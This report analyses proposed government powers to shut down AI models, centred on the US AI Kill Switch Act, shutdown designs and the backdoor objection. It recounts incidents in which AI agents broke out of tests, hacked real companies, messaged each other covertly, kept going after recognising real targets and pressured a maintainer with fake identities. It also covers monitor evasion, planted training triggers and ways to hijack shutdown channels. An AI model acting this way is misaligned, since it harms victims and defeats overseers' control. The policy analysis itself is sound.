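# Government-mandated shutdown and access powers over AI: the backdoor objection and the risk of authoritarian control

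## What a government-mandated shutdown or access capability is

A shutdown capability, which the press calls a kill switch, is the technical means to slow, suspend or stop an AI model. Several governments are considering laws that would require AI companies to maintain one and use it when officials order them to. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced such a bill in July 2026. OpenAI had just admitted that an AI system it was testing had escaped its test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, as DW reports in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). California took up the idea in September, according to The Express Tribune's *California moves to create AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Supporters want a lawful way to stop a system that its developer can no longer control. Some security specialists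 object that any such switch is a backdoor, which O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, calls "a deliberately engineered vulnerability" that attackers will want to exploit. Other critics worry more about misuse by officials. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that central control over computing power invites abuse by authoritarian governments. Some who share that worry think a state that controls powerful AI is more dangerous than the AI itself.

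### How a model runs

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which developers produce by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. A user signs in to an account, or a customer's software presents an identifying key, and a request goes over the internet to the provider. The provider's system checks the account, passes the text to chips that hold the weights in memory, and sends back what the chips compute. The provider can therefore stop the model by refusing one account, refusing every account, or taking the model off the chips. None of these steps deletes the weights, so the provider can start the model again later.

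AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, rely on a separate program to act on the model's requests. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has handled emergency stops from escalators to railways, Perez (2026) points out that a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more". The separate program, which holds the email account, sends the email and reports the result to the model, which then produces its next request. This loop repeats until the task ends or somebody interrupts it. The program often belongs to a customer of the AI company, not to the company itself, and it works through credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services. Perez argues that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the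 model produces. This argument holds only while the agent cannot reach those controls itself and somebody knows which credentials it is using.

Even a successful shutdown does not stop or undo everything an AI agent has already started. The agent may have placed orders or launched a second program on someone else's machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as the main limit of the off switch. It argues that when a harmful process runs across several systems and organisations, switching off the original system may help without ending the process or reversing its effects.

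The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and each copy runs on its holder's own machines without an account at the developer or a connection to it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and holders can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Hugging Face used this independence while fighting off the July intrusion. Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) reports that safety restrictions on US models hindered the company's defence, so it turned to a Chinese model. The company later advised other defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, partly to avoid the same lockout, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Because no outside company can withhold such a model in an emergency, no outside company can shut it down either. An official order could still reach a business that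 sells access to its own copy of an open-weight model, but it would stop only that copy.

### Where a stop can act

In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, described several levels at which a "kill switch" could interrupt an AI system, from the hardware up to the software through which it acts. In *AI Kill Switches*, they call whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner" and stress that this may not be the company that developed the model. The table lists six such levels, starting with the chip.

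| Level | Who can act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The operator of the machine; under some proposals, whoever issues the chip's licence | Every job on that chip, though a large model runs on many chips and may carry on |
| Data centre | The operator of the building, often a cloud company; the electricity supplier | All work in the building, including that of unrelated customers |
| Network | Internet and cloud companies; the network staff of an organisation under attack | Traffic to and from the blocked addresses, including other users who share them |
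| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that offers the model | The model, for every customer of that service |
| User account | The provider of the service | One customer's use, legitimate work included |
| Agent credentials | Whoever issued them, such as an employer, a bank or an email company | The agent's access to one service, and any other program that uses the same credentials |

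Most levels allow both narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Intermediate steps are also possible, such as limiting the links between chips, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists among the controls a data centre could have.

The narrow actions do less collateral damage but require more knowledge. To revoke one agent's credentials, a responder has to know which agent is doing the harm and what it is using. Cutting the power to a building requires much less information, but it disrupts everyone with work running there. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access to the service may be enough when a criminal misuses a commercial model, but that responders may need several broader measures at once, from organisations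 that have to coordinate, when an agent has escaped without its developer noticing. Before anyone issues an order, they have to work out where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

The July intrusion shows how hard it can be to identify the source of an attack. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it, and by Perez's account OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. During those four days, even a government with full power to order any developer to shut down a model presumably would not have known which developer to order to do so.

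A government may also order a restriction that matches none of the available controls. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### Four things people call backdoors

Computer security protects three properties of a system: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters the system without permission), and availability (the system works when its users need it). The distinction matters here because critics of the mandates use the word "backdoor" for at least four arrangements, which do not all endanger the same property.

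One kind of shutdown capability is a switch that the developer holds and uses on a legal order. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would issue the order and the company would carry it out. The risk is to availability, meaning whether the AI systems keep running. O'Grady accepts this and notes that it limits the comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, which exposed private messages.

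It is debatable whether such a switch is a backdoor, since the provider of a hosted model has to be able to turn it off anyway. Companies are already improving their ways of doing this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a new OpenAI procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by an agent, and the staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The software company Salesforce sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials.

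A mandate adds to these an outsider with the authority to demand a stop, whom an attacker could impersonate. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A large AI company would presumably check more carefully, but a shutdown channel is still only as safe as its check on who is using it.

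A key or licence in the government's own hands would let officials stop a system without the developer's cooperation. The usual example is a chip that runs only while it has valid authorisation, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024. In the version that HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes, each chip holds a cryptographic certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically and could revoke. The threat is again to availability, but on a larger scale, because a lapsed licence stops everything on the chip and anyone who steals or misuses the regulator's key can affect every chip that depends on it. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, also warned that the US government could unilaterally shut down chip users' computing, at home or abroad.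 *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments hold their own switches, with drills every six months in which all advanced AI services go offline for five minutes.

Government access differs from shutdown in that it can do harm without interrupting a service. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, separates the American power to cut off a service from the power to make a provider hand over data, and observes that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, treated the two as one when she presented new rules in June. Under the US CLOUD Act, for instance, American authorities can compel a US company to produce data that it stores in another country, which threatens confidentiality. Encryption helps if the provider does not hold the key, since an order then yields only scrambled files. It helps less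 with AI, because a service normally needs readable text to process it. Confidential computing, which protects data during processing, is narrowing this gap for inference.

Access can also mean access to the model itself, and the risk then depends on what officials may do with it. Several large AI companies have voluntarily agreed to show US authorities new models before release, and already do so. Officials who only put test questions to a model pose little threat to its users. If they could change the model's weights or the provider's standing instructions, they would threaten its integrity, and users might not notice that the answers had changed.

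The last type is the hidden trigger, an input that makes a model behave in a way someone planted during training without its users' knowledge. For example, a model that normally writes sound computer code might write code with a security hole when its input contains a particular phrase. A few hundred malicious documents in the training data can be enough to plant a trigger, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could carry such flaws, which someone could exploit later. Hidden triggers primarily damage integrity, but they could also make a model leak secrets or stop working.

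A hidden trigger is stored in the model's weights, so it works in a downloaded copy as well as a hosted one, with no official order or connection to the developer. The Lieu and Moran bill does not require one. It lists stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending accounts and shutting the system down, all of which a provider can do from outside the model. Anyone who argues against the bill on the basis of hidden triggers therefore also needs a reason to think that shutdown mandates would lead a government or a developer to plant them.

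### Two questions in one debate

Much of the public argument reduces the issue to "is this a backdoor?", which combines two separate questions. Someone might trust the government with a shutdown power but doubt that anyone can build the switch securely, or accept that the engineering is sound but not want officials to have the switch. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, seems closer to the second view. Although his company was the victim in July, he is ambivalent about giving federal officials too much authority over AI companies, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

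Whether the capability is safe to build depends mostly on security engineering, specifically on whether a company or government can keep a working switch, key or access channel without giving attackers a way in or making the service less reliable for those who depend on it. The answer may well be yes for a switch inside a company that already runs the servers and no for a licence built into millions of chips.

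Even perfect engineering would not settle whether the state should hold this power, because that is a question about institutions. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find that current proposals leave it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. To these questions we can add who could overrule the order, and how quickly.

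## The case for letting governments shut down AI models

Supporters of a shutdown law argue that AI models have already acted outside their developers' limits, and that a developer may be slow to stop a model or unwilling to lose the income from it. They also argue that officials should work out how to order a shutdown before they need to. Lieu and Moran mainly cite a run of security incidents in the summer of 2026 and the government's improvised action against Anthropic that June. ControlAI, which backs their bill and also wants an international switch, puts more weight on competition between AI companies.

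### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got onto the internet anyway and searched for the test answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold. Agents working on separate tasks had found a way to leave one another messages and shared what they discovered. Over several days from 10 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging.

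The damage seems to have been modest. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Such tampering would have been much worse because it could have spread to anyone who used the files. OpenAI's models did copy some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data.

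In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that the most worrying part is that the models had no malice. He says they were only trying to finish a test, so we should ask what they would do for someone with bad intentions. He also concludes that containment will get harder as models get smarter, and that advanced models "will stop at nothing to complete a task". That last claim goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI's records include agents that came across the shared messages, judged the activity unethical and declined to join in.

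OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in cases going back to April. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the target was real. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. The newest model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic published the report, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed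 the intrusion.

Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic therefore considers the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the models behave as intended).

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, also from tests run by Irregular. In a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access, which the model used to exploit a weakness in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta said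 it was still investigating.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs, and attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

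These reports show that models from several developers can attack real targets that nobody told them to attack. They give much less evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. All the models were taking security tests with some safeguards off, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI later repeated the Hugging Face test with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Lieu gives an example from ordinary use, an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April, but dealing with it did not require a government order.

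### Whether developers would stop in time

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before its models reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert. The worst of the intrusion had happened about a week earlier.

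OpenAI attributes the delay to poor communication and monitoring. The leaders who handled the early July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company had tools that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

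This is good evidence that a capable developer can be slow, but the evidence that one would be unwilling to act is weaker. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training of models it meant to release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. But these were internal tests, so stopping them did not cut off any paying customers. Nobody has yet seen how a large AI company would respond to a similar warning about its best-selling product.

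Google's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that companies will always volunteer information about incidents. Google knew in July that its Gemini models had broken into protected systems in three cases but, as Willison (2026) notes, did not disclose them until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google said the models had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion once they identified the target as a real company.

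ControlAI offers a more general reason to expect companies to be reluctant to shut down their models. In an essay that appears to date from 2023, it argues that the leading companies are in a stand-off in which each chief executive acknowledges that advanced AI could be catastrophic but justifies going on by saying that others would otherwise build it less safely. The same reasoning would apply to a shutdown, since a company that takes its model offline loses customers and time while its rivals carry on. An order to one company would take the decision out of its hands but would not remove that disadvantage. This may be why ControlAI wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once.

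ControlAI also worries that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to find someone with the authority to stop it. The Hugging Face case came close to this, since the victim did not know whose model was attacking it. A government contact point might have helped, if only by asking every large developer at once to check its own systems. That would have required someone to make the calls and a list of phone numbers, but no power to shut anything down.

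### Agreeing the procedure in advance

Lieu's most persuasive argument, which does not depend on models escaping, is that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." In June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what may go to foreigners, to get two of Anthropic's models taken offline. Lieu says officials had to improvise with a trade instrument that wasn't designed for AI emergencies. They had no defined threshold for acting and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

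This argument could appeal even to people who distrust the government. If officials are going to shut down models anyway, a statute that specifies when they may do so and requires them to report to Congress could be better than a power with neither constraint. But Lieu and Moran's bill adds a new power without limiting the old one. It amends only the Homeland Security Act and leaves export controls unchanged, so a future administration could use whichever was more convenient.

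Lieu also presents the switch as ordinary. He points to emergency stops in factories and subways, the remote erase function on a stolen iPhone, and the agencies that order recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The machine's owner or operator controls the factory stop and the iPhone function, so these examples support requiring companies to have a switch but not letting officials order its use. Recalls are a better precedent for a government order. But they usually take effect gradually, whereas a hospital or bank that had built its work around an AI model could lose it within minutes.

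Voters seem to favour the requirement. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites AI Policy Institute polling in which 86% of voters, with majorities in both parties, supported making developers keep a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the release describes it, the question was about the capability, so the figure does not show how many would let the Department of Homeland Security decide when to use it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues in the release that a switch would also help the industry, because developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from competitors who cannot. Moran says that AI should keep advancing while humans keep the ability to control it.

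ControlAI would go further than the bill. Besides switches for companies and governments, it proposes an international one based on computing power. If a world leader had evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of computing was catastrophically dangerous, that leader would tell the others, and each country would shut down any system approaching that size. The essay compares this to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. But the hotline only carries messages, while the proposed switch would require governments to act quickly on a rival's evidence and shut down models of their own that might have caused no harm. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US executive director, calls the bill "a great step in the right direction" but says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction from more advanced AI.

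### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill, H.R. 9917, would apply to a company that passes two financial tests. It must offer outside customers an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices. It must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of its affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The bill's text does not make clear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately. If it does, a new model could be on the market for a year or more before the Act covered it.

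Every year, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, including these thresholds, through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the technology's capabilities and its importance for national security.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The power to suspend accounts is broader than the bill's publicity suggests. It would cover any account that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, and any that poses a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. That could include many accounts that have nothing to do with a model escaping control.

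Lieu describes the response as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less would work, but the text is less strict. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring intermediate measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version, but need not adopt any of them. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An emergency order faces a firmer limit, since it must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

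An order is possible only after what the bill calls a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the model, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
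- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second requires any harm. This makes sense if the aim is to act early, because a model that hides from its monitors may be dangerous long before anyone dies. It also gives officials a lot of discretion, because the definition of loss of control has no minimum level of seriousness, and AI agents quite often do things nobody intended, most of them trivial.

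The power is also narrower than its supporters imply because the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Discovering a dangerous weakness would not be enough. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind the June action against Anthropic. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Unless this workaround had already led to one of the four kinds of incident, the Secretary could not have issued an order under this bill.

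Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, sees a drawback in the Trump administration making this decision. The company could ask for reconsideration and later go to court, but its request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

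The text gives the government no key, login or other technical means of stopping a model, so only the company could carry out the order. The company would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance through an audit, a forensic review, an inspection of the premises or data from the company's systems. They might learn a good deal about those systems, but they would not control them. This matters for the backdoor objection because there would be no government key for an attacker to steal. ControlAI's proposal differs in that it would give governments switches of their own.

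Since the government could not stop the model directly, it would depend on penalties to make a company obey. The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, in both cases after notice and a hearing. Small violations that the company corrects within 30 days do not count. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue from its models would owe all of it after 25 days. A company earning many times that could afford to hold out longer, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

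Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before newly elected members take their seats in January. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats will have the majority and have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the chamber.

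### Incidents that begin in a test

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The Hugging Face break-in and the cases at Anthropic, Meta and AISI all began in such testing, so the supporters' main evidence comes from a setting that their bill appears to exclude.

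The timing partly explains this. The draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The incident may have influenced when Lieu and Moran introduced the bill and how they presented it, but it is very unlikely to have shaped that draft.

Whether the exemption would have applied is arguable. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", and a government lawyer could say that the models had left any such environment once they were inside another company's servers. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Broadband Breakfast also points out that OpenAI had not released the model involved, but this problem seems less serious. The bill defines covered technology by the cost of its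 computing power. The requirement of availability to customers applies to the company, and OpenAI meets it with its other products. The bill would not cover a developer that kept all its models for internal use, however dangerous they were.

There is good reason to exempt some tests, because testers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and concealment to learn whether they are capable of it. If every successful test counted as an incident, companies would have to report them constantly and might test less. An exemption that ended as soon as a test affected someone else's systems would avoid most of this problem, and the break-ins of 2026 would still count as incidents. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could include this change.

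Even with that change, the bill would probably not have helped Hugging Face. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. By the time OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, it had already begun stopping the tests and Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion, so there was little left for the Secretary to shut down. OpenAI had always been able to stop its models but did not see in time that it needed to, and the bill does not require it to monitor them. The July incident is a better argument for monitoring and faster reporting than for a shutdown order. The order would matter more if a model were doing harm in public and its developer disputed the danger, which has not happened yet.

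### Models that nobody can recall

Lieu accepts that a law that works through developers cannot do much about open-weight models. In a CNBC interview reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that the bill as written would not affect them and called them "a difficult problem", since people can change whatever they want once the weights are on the internet. He did not rule out including them in an alert system later, but for now he would rather deal with closed models, because those are the ones already breaking into other companies.

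This is a sound reason to start with hosted models. Developers still controlled the models in the known incidents of 2026, and a law can be worth having without solving every problem. But the law's value will decline if open-weight models catch up. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have capabilities comparable to its July models soon. A shutdown order could then still stop an accident involving a company's own model, but an attacker could use a model that no order can shut down.

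The bill could possibly be extended through the annual revision of its definitions, in which the Secretary must consider, among other factors, how a model's weights are made available. A company that earned enough from hosting its own open-weight model might already be covered for the copy on its servers. But a developer can guarantee that it can shut down every copy of a model only if it keeps the weights to itself, so extending the duty to copies held by others would amount to a ban on releasing open-weight models above the bill's thresholds.

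## The case that a mandated capability weakens security

Several critics object to the AI Kill Switch Act even for hosted models, which a developer can reliably stop. They argue that a required shutdown capability gives attackers something worth capturing, and that the damage they could do with it will grow as banks, utilities and other essential services come to depend on AI.

### The critics' argument

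O'Grady makes this case most fully. He regards the required switch as a built-in weakness and expects the people defending it to lose to attackers "more often than not". He thinks a public mandate makes this worse because every attacker would know that American AI agents must contain the weakness. Because agents are moving into banking, online retail, power grids and water systems, the Act would build a point of failure into infrastructure that the whole economy relies on, and one compromise could interrupt many services at once.

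Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further in the title of their Washington Examiner op-ed, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They open with the kind of scenario they think inspired the bill, and comment that "good science fiction makes for bad policy." In the scenario, an AI has disabled air traffic control across the United States while planes are in the air, and is attacking the electricity grid. It has also changed the passwords on its own servers, so its controllers cannot get in to stop it.

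The break-ins of 2026 fell far short of this scenario, but models did steal credentials and take over servers, so it is less fanciful than it used to be. A switch that depends on the same passwords and servers as the model may fail when the model itself is the threat. A reliable switch needs a separate route that the model cannot reach and that nobody can block from inside the company's ordinary systems. That route would also be valuable to an intruder, because the company's administrators could not easily block it either. Making a switch more effective against a rogue model therefore also increases the harm it can do in the wrong hands. Having a person in the data centre cut the power avoids much of this problem, because a remote intruder cannot do the same, but it is slow and shuts down much more than the one model.

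Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also warned against a kill switch in August and called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun. O'Grady prefers mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. None of these measures would let officials stop a model, but they would not create a new target. Reporting and testing also address the failure that mattered most in July, which was that OpenAI noticed too late.

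O'Grady does not estimate how often attackers capture mechanisms of this kind. His main example is the Clipper chip, but misuse of a shutdown switch would be much easier to notice. An attacker with secret access to data might go undetected for years, whereas customers would notice a hostile shutdown within minutes, and the provider could restart the model after regaining control. This reduces the expected harm, though a few hours without a service can still be very serious for a hospital, or for a company under attack at the time.

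How far the damage spreads depends on how customers use the AI as well as on the switch. A water company that uses an agent to draft maintenance schedules can do without it for a day. If the agent adjusts the pumps, staff or other software must be ready to take over immediately. An ordinary outage requires the same readiness, so a company that could not survive a malicious shutdown is already vulnerable. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the model among its optional measures, but does not require customers to keep a fallback. An earlier version would be little use if an attacker had stopped the provider's entire service.

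### Three possible designs

The strength of the critics' argument depends heavily on who holds the switch and what happens when nobody uses it. The Act relies on a switch held by the developer. ControlAI wants governments to have their own switch, and several proposals from 2024 would build the control into the chips.

| Design | Who can trigger a stop | What an intruder would need | If the channel fails |
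|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's switch, used on a legal order | Authorised staff at the company | Control of the company's administrative systems, help from an employee, or a convincing forged order | The model keeps running until officials reach the company another way |
| Government key that sends the command directly | Officials who hold the key | The key, control of the machine that uses it, or a flaw in the software that receives the command | The model keeps running unless the company stops it |
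| Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence | Whoever issues the licences | The issuer's signing key, or the ability to block renewals | Chips stop as their licences run out |

### When the developer holds the switch

Providers of hosted models can already stop them, so an intruder who took over a provider's administrative systems could too, with or without the Act. Attackers would also learn little from the mandate, since anyone can work out that a company can turn off a model on its own servers. The capability itself seems to add very little weakness. Requiring companies to rehearse shutdowns might even improve security, because they would also get practice at restarting.

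Forged orders are a new risk because the bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. The bill also encourages companies to comply before they contest an order, since the order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. The company has 48 hours to request reconsideration, the Secretary has five days to answer, and a request that gets no answer counts as refused.

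However, fines come only after notice and a hearing, so a company that spends ten minutes phoning the department to confirm an order is unlikely to be penalized for the delay. The call should go to a number that both sides agreed in advance, not one in the message. The department could also sign its orders cryptographically, so the recipient can verify who sent them and that nobody has changed them. The rules that implement the Act could require these precautions, which are cheap and familiar.

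If a forged order succeeded, the company would probably discover the deception within hours and restore the service. An attacker might gain most by using the forgery to support another attack. If the defenders relied on an AI model, as Hugging Face did in July, an attacker who took that model offline just before breaking in would have a considerable advantage, even if the outage lasted only an afternoon.

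Insiders are already a danger, because a company cannot run a model unless some employees can stop it. Officials would also learn the process through the Act's compliance checks, and the department could gradually build up a file on how each large developer's shutdown works. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information requests, but this would not stop a thief or a disloyal official. The department could reduce the risk by recording only that a test succeeded.

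A bigger concern is that pressure for speed could make the developer's switch more dangerous. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to check an alert and still leaves the decision to them, but Axios reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Speed matters because an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour, but a staff member who hesitates over a strange order is also a safeguard. If shutdown is automatic, an attacker might be able to trigger it by making harmless agents look dangerous to the monitor, without stealing a key or forging an order.

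Current monitors are far from perfect. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, against 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks evaded the monitor in all ten trials, and it caught only eight every time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

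Making a monitor more sensitive helps a company miss fewer attacks but usually causes more false alarms. Suppose a provider runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, or ten a day. Pausing those ten sessions would hardly matter, but shutting down the whole service each time would make it unusable. Automatic action is therefore much safer when it affects only a single agent or account and people decide on anything broader.

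The bill does not require automatic shutdown, but its timetable does not help companies build the capability carefully. The department must issue the rule requiring a shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment, but it has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. O'Grady pointed out in August that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing, had not finished its security standards for agents. Publishing the standards first would make more sense.

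Centralisation would add to the danger. If each company receives orders by its own procedure, an attacker has to deceive or break into each one separately. The department might instead build a single system for sending orders to every covered company. This would be quicker in an emergency, but one intruder could then send false orders to all of them. Staff at each company could still question the orders, but if the companies had also automated their responses, the government would in practice be able to stop every model directly.

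### When the government holds the key

With a government key, an official signs a stop command using a secret cryptographic key. A receiver on the company's premises checks the signature and, if it is valid, stops the model without anyone's approval. This would work even if the company refused an order or took too long to obey it. No large developer has yet refused a shutdown order, so it is hard to say how much this advantage matters.

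O'Grady's argument is much stronger against this design. The company would have to install a receiver that it does not otherwise need, keep it connected at all times and let it interrupt everything. An intruder might succeed without breaking the cryptography, by taking over the official's computer or tricking the official into signing. If one key worked for every developer, anyone who stole it could stop the leading models at the same time. Separate keys would limit this, but only if officials kept them on separate systems.

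A flaw in the receiver could be worse than a stolen key. Software that can remove a model from thousands of chips needs extensive privileges, and an intruder who took control of it might be able to alter the model or read customers' data. Designers could reduce this risk by building a receiver that accepts only one fixed command and cuts the power or the network connection without touching the model's software. An intruder could then still shut the model down, but should not be able to alter it or read customers' data.

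Deciding who should be able to restart the model is harder. If the company can restart it immediately, an attacker with a stolen key can cause only a short outage, but the company can also defy a genuine order. If only the government can restart it, the company can't undo a genuine order, but a shutdown ordered by an attacker also lasts until officials regain control of their key. As a compromise, a shutdown could expire after, say, six hours unless officials confirmed it through a separate channel. That would limit the damage from one stolen key, but officials would have two channels to protect.

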